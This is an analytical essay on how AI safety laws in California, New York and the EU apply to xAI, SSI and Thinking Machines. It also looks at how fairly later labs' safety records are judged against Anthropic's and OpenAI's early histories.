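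New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final form resembles California's law, with the same computing threshold and two levels. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains that lawmakers replaced a test based on the cost of computing with the $500 million revenue test. That change matters for rich labs without sales, such as SSI, which might have fallen under the old test but doesn't fall into the stricter group under the new one. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that large developers must register by the day the law takes effect.

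The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose models. Companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which the EU published in July 2025. Signing is optional, but according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that doesn't sign has to demonstrate compliance in some other way. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic as a signatory of the whole code and xAI as a signatory of only the safety and security chapter. It doesn't list SSI or Thinking Machines.

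The EU could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that makers of the most advanced models must address risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control. The EU's AI Office sent companies its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

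### Which later labs the rules cover

xAI is almost certainly a large frontier developer. California counts the revenue of any company under common control, and Musk also controls the rocket company SpaceX. xAI has even taken the name SpaceXAI, which Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, use for it.

Whether the rules cover Thinking Machines depends on some arithmetic. A common rule of thumb puts the computing used in a model's main training at six operations for each active parameter and each token. Inkling uses 41 billion of its parameters at a time, and Thinking Machines Lab trained it on 45 trillion tokens:

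6 × (41 × 10^9) × (45 × 10^12) ≈ 1.1 × 10^25

Inkling's main training used about a ninth of the American threshold of 10^26 operations. Later training counts too, but it would have had to use eight times as much compute as the main training for the total to reach the threshold. Inkling therefore almost certainly doesn't make Thinking Machines a frontier developer in California or New York, though a much larger successor could.

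Europe may be different. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Inkling seems to be just over that threshold, but the margin is too small to be sure from a rough estimate. A company can also argue that its model doesn't pose such a risk.

SSI is the hardest to classify, because nobody outside the company knows how much computing power it has used. If it has started training a model above 10^26 operations, it must report critical safety incidents in California even though it sells nothing. Nvidia's revenue would not make SSI a large developer unless Nvidia controlled SSI, and Nvidia has only bought a stake.

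| | xAI | SSI | Thinking Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Signed in May 2024 | Not signed | Not signed |
| California, since January 2026 | Must publish a framework | At most the basic duties | Probably no duties yet |
| New York, from January 2027 | Must publish a framework | At most the basic duties | Probably no duties yet |
| European Union | Safety duties; signed one chapter of the code | Probably none until it offers a model there | General duties, and possibly the safety duties |

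Regulators depend heavily on what companies tell them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter from several civil society groups and researchers complaining that the EU's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. A secretive lab could be above a threshold without outsiders noticing.

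Holding back a model is also no longer purely a company's choice. The Future of Life Institute recounts that the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its release in June 2026. Hiscott and colleagues report that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request. When a later lab delays a model, outsiders will need to know whether it had a choice before giving it the credit Anthropic got for holding back a model in 2022.

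### A standard taken from one company

People chose Anthropic as the yardstick after it had succeeded, and they based the criteria on what it happened to have done. This would be a problem even if all the labs had started on the same day.

Suppose a new lab could take any of eight voluntary safety measures, and a conscientious lab has an even chance of taking each one. On average it takes four. If those four become the checklist, the lab scores four out of four. A second, equally conscientious lab also takes four of the eight on average, but only two of them are on the checklist, so it appears half as careful as the first.

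Other checklists would favor other labs. Thinking Machines uses outside testers and has announced grants for safety researchers who use its tools. It would do much better on a checklist that included outside testing and open weights, which let researchers study a model directly. Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights. Thinking Machines considers openness part of safety, while others think it mostly helps people who want to misuse AI, so choosing the items means taking a side in that dispute.

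The comparison also depends on which early lab is used. Inflection AI, which started as a public benefit corporation in 2022, signed the Seoul commitments but is one of the six companies on METR's list without a framework. Most of its staff left for Microsoft in 2024, and nobody uses it as a standard. If people compared later labs with the average of several labs from that period, instead of the one with the best reputation, the later labs would look more ordinary.

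The bias is probably not large enough to explain xAI's poor results. The Future of Life Institute's index covers far more than the four items of the early record, and Anthropic led in five of its six areas. However, the people who chose the index's indicators may have admired some of Anthropic's practices beforehand. The bias matters more when the gap between labs is small, or when a lab has done something useful that the four items don't cover.

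### OpenAI's first two years

OpenAI is a useful check because its early record is complete and its later history is known. Its founders announced it on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit that would develop AI for the benefit of humanity, citing the technology's dangers as one reason for starting it. The table compares the two labs at 24 months, counting Anthropic's from its incorporation.

| Item | OpenAI, December 2017 | Anthropic, January 2023 |
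|---|---|---|
| Safety research | A handful of papers, including the original one on learning from human preferences | Twelve of the thirteen early papers |
| Restraint in release | None known; no commercial product to hold back | Claude held back the previous summer |
| Safety framework | None | None |
| Governance check | Nonprofit without stockholders | Public benefit corporation; trust not yet public |

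Anthropic did better on research and restraint, though the research comparison is closer than the number of papers suggests, because OpenAI's include the 2017 paper that introduced RLHF. OpenAI did better on governance, since it had no investors and Anthropic was responsible to investors from the start. Neither had a safety framework. An outsider who applied the yardstick in December 2017 would have concluded that OpenAI was a serious lab founded in the name of safety, with an unusually strong governance structure.

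OpenAI and Anthropic each published a safety commitment 28 months after the company was announced, just outside the two years. OpenAI's was its charter, in April 2018, and Anthropic's was its scaling policy. In the charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first. The scaling policy was far more specific, since the charter has no tests or safety levels. But OpenAI's offer to stop competing entirely went further than the pause in Anthropic's policy.

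In March 2019, OpenAI created a for-profit arm to raise money from investors. In 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman but could not make the dismissal last. A good score after two years did not predict how strong the structure would be once a lot of money was involved.

One case can't show that early records are useless, and OpenAI did keep publishing safety research for years. But it suggests that governance is the least reliable part of a lab's record at two years, because a governance structure is largely untested until someone with power wants to get around it. It also shows how much a lab's research record depends on particular people, since two researchers who co-wrote the 2017 paper took their expertise with them to Anthropic.

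### Four ways to score the later labs

The order of the later labs depends on what counts toward the score. These rankings combine research, restraint, frameworks and governance, and the middle two rows involve a good deal of judgment.

| What counts | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | xAI and SSI, tied | None | Thinking Machines, with two items not yet due |
| Content | Thinking Machines | xAI | SSI |
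| Voluntariness | Thinking Machines | SSI | xAI |
| Promises kept | SSI | Thinking Machines | xAI |

Scoring by age gives a lab a point for each item it produced at the same age as Anthropic or younger, with age counted from the lab's announcement. xAI gets a point for its framework, and SSI gets one for its decision to sell no intermediate products. Thinking Machines has none because its safety tests and short delay came at a later age than Anthropic's equivalents, but it can still earn points for a framework and a governance check if it publishes them by June 2027. This rule is the easiest to apply but the most misleading, because xAI gets its point for a document that the Future of Life Institute's experts graded D.

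Thinking Machines ranks ahead of xAI on content because it tested an actual model in some depth and published the results. The reverse order would also be reasonable, because xAI's document is more complete as a framework and Thinking Machines' procedure covers perhaps three of METR's nine elements. SSI ranks last either way because it has published nothing to assess.

Counting only what a lab did without outside pressure hurts xAI most. A deadline probably prompted its draft, and the Future of Life Institute says that xAI and four other companies published their fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. xAI does deserve a little credit for signing in Seoul, since nobody forced it to. No known rule made SSI refuse to sell anything or made Thinking Machines wait for outside tests of its second-generation model, though Thinking Machines may already have been preparing for European law.

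SSI has the best record of keeping its promises, in large part because it has made only one that anyone can check. It promised to release nothing before it had a safe superintelligence, and so far it has kept that promise. xAI delivered its revised framework late and gave up its benefit corporation status. Most of Thinking Machines' promises are not due yet.

Anthropic also does worse on this last measure than on the others. It kept its promises about the trust and the ASL-3 safeguards but withdrew the pause commitment.
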